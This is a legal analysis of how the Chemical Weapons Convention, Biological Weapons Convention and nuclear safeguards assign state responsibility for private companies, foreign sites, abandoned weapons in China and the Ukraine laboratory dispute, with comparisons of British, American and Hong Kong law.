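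Article VII(1)(c) sets a minimum, and a state may go further if international law allows it. Britain did so for companies in section 3 of its Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which applies the ban to acts outside the United Kingdom by British nationals, Scottish partnerships and "bodies incorporated under the law of any part of the United Kingdom". A British company that makes nerve agent through a foreign branch therefore commits an offence under British law. Section 3 is essentially the rule that Gestri recommended.

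The 1996 Act does not cover what a subsidiary formed under foreign law does abroad. In 2001, however, Parliament made it easier to prosecute the parent. Section 50 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act makes it an offence to aid, abet, counsel or procure a foreign person to do something abroad that the 1996 Act would forbid a British person to do. "Person" includes companies, so a British parent that tells its foreign subsidiary to make a chemical weapon commits the offence, whether it gives the instruction from London or from abroad.

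American law is narrower. Section 229 of Title 18 of the United States Code forbids any person, including a corporation, to make, acquire, transfer or use a chemical weapon, or to assist or induce someone else to do so. It applies to acts abroad if "a national of the United States" commits them. The definition of a national comes from immigration law and covers citizens and others who owe permanent allegiance to the country. A prosecutor would have difficulty fitting a corporation into that definition. Section 229 also covers attacks on American nationals abroad and on US government property, but those grounds would not normally apply to a factory that has not harmed anyone.

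The United States can still prosecute an American corporation whose head office there assists a foreign subsidiary, because part of the forbidden conduct takes place on American territory. Britain and the United States differ most clearly over a foreign branch that acts on its own. Britain can charge the company, while the United States would probably have to charge the American citizens who work at the branch.

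Hong Kong kept closer to the treaty's minimum. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Chemical Weapons (Convention) Bill* (2001) extended the ban to acts abroad only by Chinese nationals who were also permanent residents of Hong Kong, and the accompanying brief cited the wording of subparagraph (c) as justification. The clause did not cover a Hong Kong company acting abroad, though the brief noted that an earlier ordinance already prohibited services intended to assist in the production of chemical weapons.

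| Who acts | British law | 18 U.S.C. 229 | Hong Kong Legislative Council bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen abroad | Covered | Covered | Covered if a Chinese national and permanent resident |
| A local company through its foreign branch | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A foreign subsidiary abroad | Not covered | Not covered on grounds of nationality | Not covered |
| A parent that helps the subsidiary from home | Covered | Covered | Covered at least partly, by the earlier ordinance |

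The OPCW has encouraged the narrower approach, perhaps unintentionally. Its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010) contains sample clauses for governments drafting legislation. A footnote advises them to ensure that the word "person" in the offences includes companies, but the sample clause on acts abroad begins with "Any natural person". A government that copies both clauses will have an offence that covers companies' acts at home but not abroad. The kit presents its clauses as illustrations rather than model provisions, so a government can delete the word "natural".

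The sample clause is even narrower than the treaty for places under a state's control but outside its jurisdiction, such as occupied territory. There too the clause mentions only natural persons, while Article VII(1)(b), the treaty's rule for those places, also covers companies.

The OPCW counts how many states have extended their penal law abroad. By 31 July 2025, 132 of the 193 parties had reported doing so in full and nine in part. A year earlier, the figures were 131 and seven. In 2013, when the current counting method began, 122 had done so in full, so progress since then has been slow.

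These figures cover only the law on citizens. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) defines the measure as the extension of penal law to acts anywhere by natural persons of the state's nationality. Britain and a state that ignores companies abroad can therefore both meet it in full. No OPCW figure shows how many states have followed the British example.

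The count is only approximate, even as a measure of the law on citizens, because governments report on themselves. In 2025, 136 governments replied to the OPCW's request for information, and the OPCW generally carried over earlier entries for the rest. Fifty-two parties have no reported law of this kind, even in part. Some of them have little legislation on chemical weapons of any sort, but in the 2024 table Bahrain, Ecuador and Honduras had adopted every basic measure except this one.

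### Can states prosecute the people instead?

A defender of Article VII(1)(c) could reply that it does not need to mention companies, because a company can act only through people. If a state can punish the company's directors and engineers, it can stop the company. Prison may frighten a director more than a fine on the company would, since shareholders bear the fine. The conviction of Imhausen-Chemie's managing director shows that a state can punish the head of a firm.

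The argument is strongest when senior staff come from the company's home state and know what they are making. The clause covers them even if they work for a foreign subsidiary in a state outside the treaty. People who help them may also be liable, because the OPCW's sample law includes offences of assisting, encouraging and conspiring. These would cover an engineer who designed the reactor for a nerve agent but never handled the agent.

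But a company's staff need not share its nationality. Suppose a parent company in State A owns a subsidiary in State B, which has not joined the convention. The subsidiary's managing director is a citizen of State A, and its forty chemists are citizens of State B. State A must have a law that covers the managing director. If a citizen of State B replaces her, State A is no longer obliged to punish anyone at the plant, although the owner, equipment and product are the same. If her replacement instead comes from one of the 52 parties that have not reported such a law, that state may be unable to prosecute either.

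It is also hard to prove what each person knew. Many chemicals and much equipment have peaceful uses, and a company can divide the work so that few employees understand its purpose. The American offence, section 229, requires knowledge. When the U.S. Department of Justice defended a conviction under it, the department described the section as a broad ban on "knowing use of a chemical weapon". The OPCW's sample law lets each government choose what state of mind the offence requires, and its examples include standards as low as recklessness and gross negligence. A lower standard makes it easier to convict managers who avoided asking questions, but it also exposes engineers who made honest mistakes to prosecution.

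Prosecutors also need the suspect and the evidence. A state cannot arrest anyone in another state without that state's consent. Article VII(2) requires parties to give each other appropriate legal assistance, but it does not bind states outside the treaty. The convention also lacks an "extradite or prosecute" clause, which would require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to hand the person over or prosecute them itself.

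Academics in the Harvard Sussex Program drafted a treaty, published in *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998), that would have required states to establish criminal jurisdiction over biological and chemical weapons offences and to extradite or prosecute suspects. It was modelled on treaties from the 1970s on crimes such as aircraft hijacking and hostage-taking. It would have made it much harder for the chemists from State B to travel safely. But states have not adopted the draft, and its purpose, according to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, was to make individuals criminally liable. It would not have given the parent's home state a duty to control the company.

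A conviction also constrains a company less than an order to the company itself. It can remove a director, but the company can appoint a replacement and keeps its plant, patents and bank accounts. A government with authority over the company can order it to stop, and can withdraw its licences or seize its assets at home. The government may be able to act before anyone has made a weapon, when prosecutors would struggle to prove a crime.

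Individual liability is least useful for duties that belong to the business as a whole. The convention depends on declarations and inspections as well as criminal law, and the state where a plant is located is the one that must declare it and open it to inspectors. If that state has not joined, nobody has to report the subsidiary's production to the OPCW, however many citizens of member states work there. Those workers' governments may have laws that punish them for making a weapon, but the treaty gives the governments no routine way to find out if they do.

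## Who answers for a site when one state owns it and another holds the territory?

When a government has a site in another country, the Chemical Weapons Convention makes that government answer for the inspection and requires the host state to help. If one state abandoned chemical weapons in another, both must destroy them, but the state that left them pays. Both rules concern what governments own or leave behind, so they probably do not cover a privately owned plant.

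The inspection rules are in the treaty's Verification Annex. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a "Host State" as a state on whose territory another party has facilities subject to inspection. The "inspected State Party" is the state that has to give the inspectors access and answer their questions. This is normally the party on whose territory the site is located, but a party is also the inspected State Party when inspectors visit its facility on a host state's territory.

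Read literally, those definitions can make two states the inspected State Party at once, because an inspection of State D's depot in State C also takes place on State C's territory. Paragraphs 19 to 21 of Part II of the annex resolve this overlap for three situations.

| Where the site is | Inspected State Party | Duty of the state that holds the territory | If inspectors cannot get in |
|---|---|---|---|
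| A party's facility on another party's territory (paragraph 19) | The party whose facility it is | Facilitate the inspection and provide support | The paragraph offers no excuse |
| A party's facility on a non-party's territory (paragraph 20) | The party whose facility it is | None, because the treaty does not bind it | The party whose facility it is must show that it took all necessary measures |
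| A place on a party's territory under a non-party's jurisdiction or control (paragraph 21) | None | Take all necessary measures, as if it were both inspected state and host | The party that holds the territory must show that it took all necessary measures |

### How the two states share an inspection

Suppose State D's defence ministry owns a depot in State C, and both states are parties to the treaty. Under paragraph 19, State D has the rights and obligations of the inspected state. Its staff brief the inspectors, show them the site and supply the information they ask for. State C must "facilitate" the inspection and give the team the support it needs to work on time. If the inspectors have to cross a third party's territory to reach the depot, that state must let them through.

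Under other paragraphs of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the OPCW must notify State C and State D at the same moment. Both must have accepted the inspectors beforehand, so State C can keep an inspector out of State D's depot by rejecting that person when the OPCW first proposes the name, but not after receiving notice of an inspection. When the team lands, the state that receives it must ensure immediate entry and help it reach the site within 12 hours. In practice, State C does much of this work because it controls the border and the roads.

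This split is sensible because State D knows what is in the depot and can give orders to the staff, while State C has the police. But either state can spoil an inspection, and paragraph 19 does not specify what happens if State C closes the road. State D would presumably argue that State C had broken its own duty to help.

If the depot is in a country that has never joined the treaty, State D is still the inspected State Party, but the host has no treaty duties. Paragraph 20 requires State D to take "all necessary measures" to ensure that inspections can go ahead. State D must also take all necessary measures to get the host to accept the inspectors assigned to State D, and this duty applies before anyone has asked for an inspection.

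Paragraph 21 covers the reverse case. Suppose a non-party has a military base in State C, which is a party, and another party demands an inspection because it suspects the base holds chemical weapons. Because the base's owner has no duties under the treaty, State C must do, as far as it can, what would be required of both an inspected state and a host. Under the treaty's definitions, however, State C is expressly not the inspected State Party here. This probably protects it from obligations it could not meet, since inspectors normally have a right to unimpeded access and State C may be unable to get them past a foreign army's guards. The ordinary rules would still apply to any facility of State C's own inside the base, such as a laboratory.

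### What counts as "all necessary measures"?

The annex does not list the measures. "All necessary measures" has to mean something closer to every lawful step open to the state, because paragraphs 20 and 21 both provide for a state that took all necessary measures and still failed to get the inspectors in. Read literally, the phrase would rule out that case, since a state that failed must have left out something necessary.

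State D could show that it asked the host for permission, raised the refusal with the host's ministers, offered to cover the costs and ordered its own staff to open the gates. It has to produce this evidence itself. That makes the standard stricter than an ordinary duty to try, under which a critic would have to prove that State D had done nothing.

The timing of those steps is a harder problem. State D has the most bargaining power before it builds anything, when it can refuse to sign a lease that doesn't allow inspections. If it signs such a lease and the host later turns inspectors away, State D will struggle to argue that it took all necessary measures, because it skipped the easiest one. The same logic could require State D to close a facility that inspectors can't visit. The text does not state that requirement, and a government with an expensive site abroad would certainly resist that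 reading. These paragraphs also don't name anyone to judge the evidence, though the obvious candidate would be the OPCW's Executive Council, the smaller body of member states that oversees compliance.

### Does a private plant count as a facility "of" a state?

Paragraphs 19 and 20 apply to the facilities "of" a State Party. The annex does not specify whether these include plants owned by the state's companies or only those its government owns or runs.

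The wider reading has some support. The rules on industry define "facility" as a plant site, a plant or a production unit, without mentioning ownership. Most such sites are privately owned. People also talk about a country's factories without meaning that the government owns them.

The narrower reading is better, mainly because it fits the rest of the treaty. State C has to declare a foreign-owned acetone plant on its territory, since the treaty's duties over peaceful industry depend on location. The wider reading would make State D answer for the inspection of a plant it had never declared and might not know about. It would also require a test for which companies belong to State D, including how to treat subsidiaries and joint ventures, and the annex has no such test. The drafters failed to agree on whether a state controls the products of a company it partly owns, so it would be odd if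 they had settled that question through their choice of a preposition.

The narrow reading also leaves some cases unclear. A plant that State D's ministry rents and runs is probably State D's facility, even if a local landlord owns the building. It is less clear whether a plant counts as State D's if it belongs to a company whose shares State D owns. Under the rule in *Barcelona Traction*, a company's assets do not belong to its shareholders, so a government might take a site out of paragraph 20 by transferring it to a company. An inspector could answer that the site is still covered because the government runs it, and the annex does not settle the question.

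If private plants fall outside these paragraphs, little changes as long as the plant is on a party's territory. State C is then the inspected State Party as usual, and it can send the police if the owner refuses to let inspectors in. The OPCW does not have to notify State D, and these paragraphs do not oblige State D to make the parent company hand over records from its head office.

The difference is much larger on a non-party's territory. If State D's ministry owns the plant, State D must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in. If a company from State D owns an identical plant next door, no state has a duty to let inspectors see it. This rarely matters for chemicals because so few states are outside the convention. It would matter more for data center inspections under a new AI treaty with few members.

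### Why both Japan and China must destroy the weapons

The largest case of divided responsibility under the convention involves weapons that the Japanese army left in China before and during the Second World War. Many are still in the ground. The treaty's term for them is "abandoned chemical weapons", which covers weapons that a state left on another state's territory after 1 January 1925 without that state's consent.

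Article I requires both China and Japan to destroy the weapons. Paragraph 2 applies to China because the weapons are on its territory. Paragraph 3 applies to Japan because it requires each party to destroy all the chemical weapons it abandoned on another party's territory. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* calls this a "joint and severable" obligation, which means that each state would still have to destroy all the weapons if the other stopped doing its part.

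The negotiators argued at length over who should destroy abandoned chemical weapons. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), many delegations wanted the duty to stay with the state where the weapons were. Others objected that this would "punish the victim" and that the state that had abandoned the weapons should destroy them. Consultations led by Brotodiningrat, an Indonesian ambassador, produced a compromise. Article I puts a duty on both states, but the Verification Annex puts the main burden on the abandoning state, which must provide all the necessary money, technology, experts and facilities. The territorial state must provide "appropriate cooperation".

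The compromise also shaped the wording of Article I. Paragraph 2 requires a state to destroy "chemical weapons", while paragraph 3 requires it to destroy "all chemical weapons" it abandoned. The chairman of the negotiations recorded that this difference was a precondition for agreement, but he did not explain its legal effect. It seems to signal that the abandoning state has the heavier duty, although a state in China's position could not easily argue that it may keep some of the weapons because paragraph 2 omits "all".

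The rule for abandoned weapons is narrower than paragraph 20 in one respect. The *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains that a party that abandoned weapons in a country outside the convention must declare the ones it knows about. It has to destroy them only if it now has jurisdiction or control over the place, for example because they are under one of its military bases. So if China had stayed out of the convention, Japan would have had to declare the weapons but could have left them there.

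This rule also has no equivalent for companies. If a foreign chemical company secretly made weapons in State C and then fled, its home state would owe nothing under this rule, which applies only when a state abandoned the weapons.

### How the work is done

Japan cannot dig up weapons in China without China's permission, so the two governments have to agree on nearly every stage. Their current arrangements are in the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022* (2022), which they drafted together and the Executive Council adopted.

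The process usually starts when China tells Japan about a suspected find. Japan investigates, often jointly with China, and declares any Japanese chemical weapons to the OPCW. The weapons are kept in storehouses until Japan can destroy them. Japan uses mobile plants for stocks from several provinces and a large fixed plant at Haerbaling, the biggest burial site, in the north-eastern province of Jilin. OPCW inspectors verify the destruction. Japan must also search for information on where its former army left weapons and pass it on to China.

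The plan does not define the "appropriate cooperation" that China promises at each site. That cooperation includes joint investigations and joint planning of the storehouses, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also counts its efforts to keep the work going safely during the pandemic.

### How much Japan has destroyed

In June 2017, the OPCW (2017) reported that about 56,000 items had been found in more than 90 places and about 46,000 had been destroyed. These figures did not include an estimated 330,000 items buried at Haerbaling.

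Both totals have since grown a great deal. The recent figures come from statements published by the Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands, from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) and from *Statement* by Michii (2026), Japan's ambassador to the OPCW.

| Date | Items declared | Items destroyed | Declared but not destroyed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
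| End of May 2025 | About 153,700 | About 127,000 | About 26,700 | Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands |
| 31 August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 | About 30,055 | Embassy of Japan in the Netherlands |
| 31 January 2026 | 174,417 | 149,378 | 25,039 | OPCW |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 | Michii |

Japan destroyed more than 22,000 items in the nine months from the end of May 2025, a rate of about 30,000 a year, compared with an average of about 10,000 a year over the previous eight years. But the backlog grew, because Japan declared more than 29,000 new items in the same nine months. By February 2026 it had destroyed about 82 percent of the declared items, almost the same share as in 2017.

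The declared backlog is also the smaller part of what remains to be destroyed. If the 2017 estimate for Haerbaling was right, some 200,000 items had still not been declared in February 2026. Destroying these and the backlog would take about eight years at the recent pace. That figure is only a rough guide, because the 2017 estimate is itself rough and the large plant may speed up.

### The deadlines

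The treaty originally gave Japan until 2007, ten years after it entered into force, to destroy the weapons, as Global Times' *China urges Japan to fully, thoroughly destroy its abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) notes. Later deadlines fell in 2012, 2016 and 2022. The plan adopted in 2022 sets the end of 2027 as the date for finishing the destruction of the weapons at Haerbaling and the stored weapons that Japan had declared by the end of 2022.

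China says Japan has missed four deadlines for destroying abandoned chemical weapons and may well miss a fifth. Its delegation made the complaint in The Hague in November 2026, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The delegation also said Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22 percent compared with 2025. Spending had already fallen by 6.8 percent in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025), which cites Japan's own progress report. Japan says it has made the utmost efforts and invested enormous resources.

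The cut is worrying with a year to go, but it does not by itself show that Japan is slowing down. Destruction ran well above its earlier average in the second half of 2025, when spending was already falling. China's other complaints may matter more. It wants better information on burial sites and faster excavation, and Japan cannot destroy weapons that nobody has found. It also wants Japan to treat contaminated soil and water, though Japan could dispute that demand because Article I(3) covers only the weapons.

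The OPCW has given the sites more attention but has not sided with China on who is to blame. Its Director-General, the chair of the Executive Council and diplomats from 12 countries visited Jilin between 31 August and 5 September 2026, according to *Japan urged to thoroughly destroy its chemical weapons abandoned in China* (2026), another Xinhua report. In November, the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, called the work difficult but necessary.

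China also has some influence over what happens if Japan falls behind, because the 2022 plan requires both governments to agree on any new dates before sending them to the Executive Council for approval. They might do so, for instance, if newly declared weapons have to take priority or if something outside both governments' control delays the work. The 2027 date does not cover all the weapons. The plan says only that Japan will finish with those at Liaoyuan as early as possible, and it gives no completion date for those still buried at Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun.

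## What does the Biological Weapons Convention require of a state whose laboratories are private?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) requires a state to outlaw biological weapons work in private laboratories and to take whatever measures are necessary to prevent it. The convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, so other governments have little way of checking whether a state complies. The convention also leaves open whether a state is automatically in breach when a company on its territory makes a weapon.

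Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, making, storing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. The duty applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), reproduces the article.

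A state prohibits something by passing a law, but preventing it also takes measures such as licences, inspections and police work. Pearson and Sims (1998) note in *National Implementation Measures* that Article IV does not contain the word "legislation". Most governments that reported any response had either passed a law implementing the treaty's bans or decided their existing laws were enough.

Private laboratories are hard to regulate under this treaty because the ban depends on purpose. A company may grow a strain of anthrax bacteria to make a vaccine but not to make a weapon. A government therefore has to find out why a laboratory has an agent and whether the quantity fits that purpose.

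### Activities and objects

Article II deals with the stocks that exist when a state joins. States had nine months from the convention's entry into force to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to NTI, an American non-profit organization. A state that joins now should have finished by the time it joins, according to the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011).

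"Jurisdiction or control" refers to objects in Article II and to activities in Article IV. Suppose a company in State C has a freezer full of toxin intended for weapons on the day the state joins. Article II obliges the state to destroy the toxin or put it to peaceful use, even though the state has never owned or held it. If the company instead starts production a year after the state joins, Article IV applies.

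The Chemical Weapons Convention refers to a "place" under a state's jurisdiction or control, but neither of these articles does, which leaves more room for argument about companies abroad. Suppose a company from State D makes the toxin at its branch in State C. State D may regulate its own company anywhere, so a lawyer could argue that the branch's work is "under its jurisdiction" and that State D must prevent it.

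The drafting history suggests that Article IV does not require a state to regulate its nationals' conduct abroad. Dahlitz reports a claim that the socialist states proposed wording to remove the territorial limits of jurisdiction during the BWC negotiations. The proposal reportedly failed on the ground that a state could not be responsible for what people and companies did without its authority in places where it had no jurisdiction or control. This evidence is second-hand, but later practice is consistent with it. In 1991 the parties invited states to consider regulating the conduct of their nationals abroad, which would have been odd if Article IV already required it.

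### What the review conferences added

The parties meet about every five years to review the convention and adopt a final declaration by consensus. These declarations do not amend the treaty, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement among the parties about a treaty's meaning counts when lawyers interpret it. However, some of the declarations only encourage states to act, which is weak evidence of what the treaty already requires.

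In 1986, on an East German initiative, the parties noted the importance of measures to guarantee compliance within the territory under a state's jurisdiction or control. This wording was narrower than Article IV because it left out "anywhere". Ukraine got the word restored in 1991.

The 1991 conference also adopted an American proposal on conduct abroad. It invited each state to consider applying its measures, "if constitutionally possible and in conformity with international law", to "actions taken anywhere by natural persons possessing its nationality". Pearson and Sims note that this closely matched the clause on nationals in the draft Chemical Weapons Convention, and like that clause it left out companies. The 1996 conference repeated the invitation.

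In 2006 the parties added companies by referring to "actions taken anywhere by natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", a text reproduced in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Previous Agreements, Understandings and Proposals on Enhancing National Implementation* (2007). Earlier conferences had invited states to consider such measures, but the 2006 conference called on states to adopt them, including criminal laws. It kept the proviso about constitutions and international law, and the 2011 conference repeated the text.

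The BWC parties' political appeal on companies abroad therefore goes further than the legal requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a state that ignores its own company's foreign branch probably has not broken the BWC. The 2006 wording also leaves out subsidiaries formed under foreign law, because under the ordinary rule they do not have the parent's nationality.

Few governments told the others what they had done to implement the treaty. A study that Pearson and Sims cite found in 1991 that "very few" parties had adopted national measures. Nobody could count the laws that states had sent to the United Nations, because its staff had mislaid the file in New York. The 1991 conference therefore added a form with yes-or-no questions about legislation to the treaty's confidence-building measures, a set of annual declarations. By June 1992, fewer than twenty governments had responded,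 including those that only ticked a box marked "Nothing to declare". In 2011, the BWC Seventh Review Conference recorded only a slight rise since 2006 in the share of parties submitting the declarations.

### Which state would have received investigators?

In the 1990s, the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added investigations to the convention. The draft had to identify the state that would receive the investigators. The negotiating body's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group* (1999) contains two definitions of the "receiving State Party", both in square brackets, which mark text that governments had not agreed on.

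The versions differ when one state has a facility in another. Suppose State D's army runs a laboratory in State C, and both states are parties. One version covers both the state where the investigation takes place and the state whose facility it is, so State C and State D would both qualify. The other expressly excludes the host state, which leaves only State D. The definitions in the Chemical Weapons Convention overlap in a similar way, and a separate paragraph resolves the overlap.

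Neither version mentions private ownership. The alternative makes a state responsible for facilities outside its territory that are "under its jurisdiction or control". If a company from State D owns a laboratory in State C, the more sensible reading makes State C the receiving state, since it has authority over everyone on the site. Otherwise, State D would have to receive investigators at a building that its officials could not enter without State C's consent. But the alternative applies "jurisdiction or control" to facilities as well as areas, so it did not rule out treating ownership alone as enough to make State D responsible.

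Governments never had to settle the point, because the negotiations came to a halt in 2001.

### Is a company's breach also the state's breach?

A company's secret weapons work in State C is not normally an act of the state. But State C can still breach the Convention by failing to prevent that work, depending on how much Article IV requires of it.

Dahlitz argued that the language of most arms-control treaties indicates strict liability, so that a prohibited act alone proves non-compliance. The only exception she mentioned was *force majeure*, an irresistible event outside the state's control.

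In other areas of law, state responsibility usually means paying for damage after it has happened. In arms control, someone might use a weapon a decade after the export that made it possible, and the victim would struggle to trace the exporter. The state's duty therefore has to apply before anyone suffers harm.

State practice gives Dahlitz limited support. She found that governments accused of letting companies break arms-control rules had not defended themselves by saying the companies were private. But they had mostly declined to comment because they expected nobody to take legal action, and silence does not amount to accepting liability. She also wavers in her passage on prevention, where she refers to a state's "duty to take due care", which sounds more like a duty to make an effort.

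This kind of duty is known as due diligence. A state breaches it only by failing to make reasonable efforts. The International Court of Justice applied this standard in 2007, in Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. The Court held that a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but does not have to succeed. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. The duty begins when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. On that basis, the Court found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, although it had not committed the genocide itself.

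The judges cautioned that they were not setting a rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something. Still, their reasoning fits Article IV well, because the article requires a state to take "necessary measures" but not to guarantee that they will work. States have used much stronger wording when they wanted to take direct responsibility for private conduct. Article IV has no clause like the one Dahlitz quotes from the Outer Space Treaty, under which states bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of non-governmental bodies.

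Due diligence is therefore the better reading of "prevent". The duty to "prohibit" is stricter, since passing a law is normally within a state's power. The two readings give different answers only when a government has done its job and a company has deceived it:

| What happens in State C | Dahlitz's strict reading | Due-diligence reading |
|---|---|---|
| There is no law against biological weapons, and nobody makes one | Breach of the duty to prohibit | Breach of the duty to prohibit |
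| Officials ignore a credible warning, and a company makes a weapon | Breach | Breach |
| Officials license and inspect laboratories competently, but a company hides its work and makes a weapon | Breach | Probably no breach |

The genocide judgment fits arms control less well in one respect. The Court held that a state breaks its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place. If the same rule applied to Article IV, a government could leave its laboratories unsupervised for years and remain in compliance until a company made a weapon. Dahlitz's point about prevention is a good reply, and the wording of Article IV supports her here, because a state that has not taken the necessary measures has already failed to do what the article requires.

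The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, best known for its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had also tried to make biological weapons. Pearson and Sims cite the attack as evidence that states need criminal laws against such weapons. But Japan had already reported in 1992 that it had legislation implementing the BWC. On the strict reading, Japan was in breach as soon as the sect produced an agent for use as a weapon. On the due-diligence reading, whether Japan was in breach depends on what its authorities knew or should have known, and what they did about it.

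Under strict liability, a government that uncovered a secret laboratory and announced it would be proving its own breach. A due diligence standard avoids this problem, but it is difficult to apply without inspectors because other states can see little of a government's efforts.

### The dispute over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, the parties argued about a different way a state can be connected to a laboratory, by funding it. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine that February, alleged that the United States was funding a network of biological weapons laboratories there. It raised the claim at the UN Security Council on 11 and 18 March and again on 13 May. On 29 June it formally requested a consultative meeting of the BWC's parties, according to *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022). Article V provides for such consultations, and this was only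 the second formal meeting of its kind in the convention's history.

Delegations from 89 parties attended eight closed sessions in Geneva between 5 and 9 September (Quinn, 2022, *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*). The United States and Ukraine gave detailed presentations in reply to Russia's allegations. The American government did not deny working with Ukraine. A State Department press statement described the work as "peaceful U.S. cooperation with Ukraine" and the allegations as disinformation (Price, 2022, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*).

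The final report of the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) recorded that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome, though the debate was lopsided. Only Russia formally accused the United States or Ukraine of a breach, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. Eight states gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the two accused governments. But a finding required consensus, so Russia could block one that cleared them.

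Russia then invoked Article VI, which lets a party complain to the Security Council. No state had used it before. The Independent reported that Russia circulated a 310-page document alleging that the US Defense Department supported military biological activity in Ukraine. Russia's draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate.

On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for the draft in the Council, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance*. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so the draft would have failed even without the vetoes.

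The main objection was that Russia had not provided enough evidence to justify an investigation. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes several members as arguing this and pointing to repeated statements by UN disarmament officials that the United Nations knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. According to CBW Events (2022), which reports on BWC meetings, specialists in peaceful biological research could see nothing in the published material that was inconsistent with peaceful work.

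The dispute therefore did not establish when a state is responsible for a laboratory that it funds abroad. The BWC does not restrict funding for peaceful work. If the work were for weapons, Ukraine would have duties under Article IV because the laboratories are on its territory. The American position would depend mainly on Article I, which bans a state from developing biological weapons itself, and Article III, which bans it from helping others to acquire them.

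Article III is less clear about assistance to private recipients. It forbids a party to transfer biological weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assistance mentions only states, groups of states and international organizations. Read literally, it might allow a government to pay a private foreign laboratory for weapons work, provided that it sent no agents or equipment. The Seventh Review Conference tried to rule out this reading by declaring that Article III covers recipients at the international, national and "sub-national" levels. Commissioning the work could also count as developing the weapon, which Article I forbids.

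Funding a foreign laboratory might also give a state "control" of it under Article IV. A research grant with few conditions probably would not. A contract that let the state choose the experiments and stop the work would make a much stronger case for control. The BWC has no test for this, whereas nuclear safeguards have a specific rule on state-funded research.

In the genocide judgment, the Court held that Serbia's considerable financial and military support for the Bosnian Serb army did not make the army's acts at Srebrenica Serbia's own. But it treated Serbia's close ties to the army as a source of influence that Serbia should have used. By analogy, a state does not commit a laboratory's breaches merely by funding it, but it may be able to do more than most states to prevent them. Article IV would require it to use that influence only if the work were also on its territory or under its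 jurisdiction or control.

### Verification talks in 2026

The review conference that followed the Council vote in late 2022 set up a working group to strengthen the convention, whose subjects include compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft report, formally or in informal talks. The agreed text includes nearly all the points on what future verification discussions should cover.

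The remaining text includes some of the hardest issues. In August, the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements. The group works by consensus, and agreement on individual paragraphs lapses unless governments accept the whole report. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions.

The Ukraine dispute also still affects the talks. Russia wants the group to consider its proposal to include overseas military laboratories in the confidence-building measures. Declaring these laboratories would draw attention to what a state does outside its territory, but a measure limited to military laboratories would not cover a private company's laboratory abroad.

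The working group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". An agreement would not immediately create an inspectorate, because the draft leaves verification to a further working group.

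## How do nuclear safeguards assign material and research that cross borders?

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) relies on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's safeguards combine accounting and inspection to check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from power stations and laboratories to bombs.

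In most cases, the state where nuclear material is located must account for it, and a rule sets when that duty passes to another state. If a state funds, authorizes or controls research that uses no nuclear material, it must declare that research even if the work takes place abroad. Neither duty depends on the nationality of the company involved.

### Which material the treaty covers

Article III(1) of the NPT binds only non-nuclear-weapon states. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties must accept safeguards on their "source or special fissionable material", which covers uranium, thorium and plutonium. The duty extends to all peaceful nuclear activities on the state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere".

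Any one of these links is enough to require safeguards. A foreign-owned reactor in State C falls under State C's safeguards because it is on State C's territory. Control matters mainly for facilities outside a state's territory. If State D's energy ministry ran a reactor in a country that had never joined the treaty, State D would have to accept safeguards on the fuel, but inspectors would still need the host country's permission to enter.

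The wording is almost the same as in Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, so a lawyer could again argue that a company's reactor abroad is under the jurisdiction of the company's home state. But safeguards depend on detailed accounts of nuclear material, and the home state is poorly placed to keep them for a reactor in another country.

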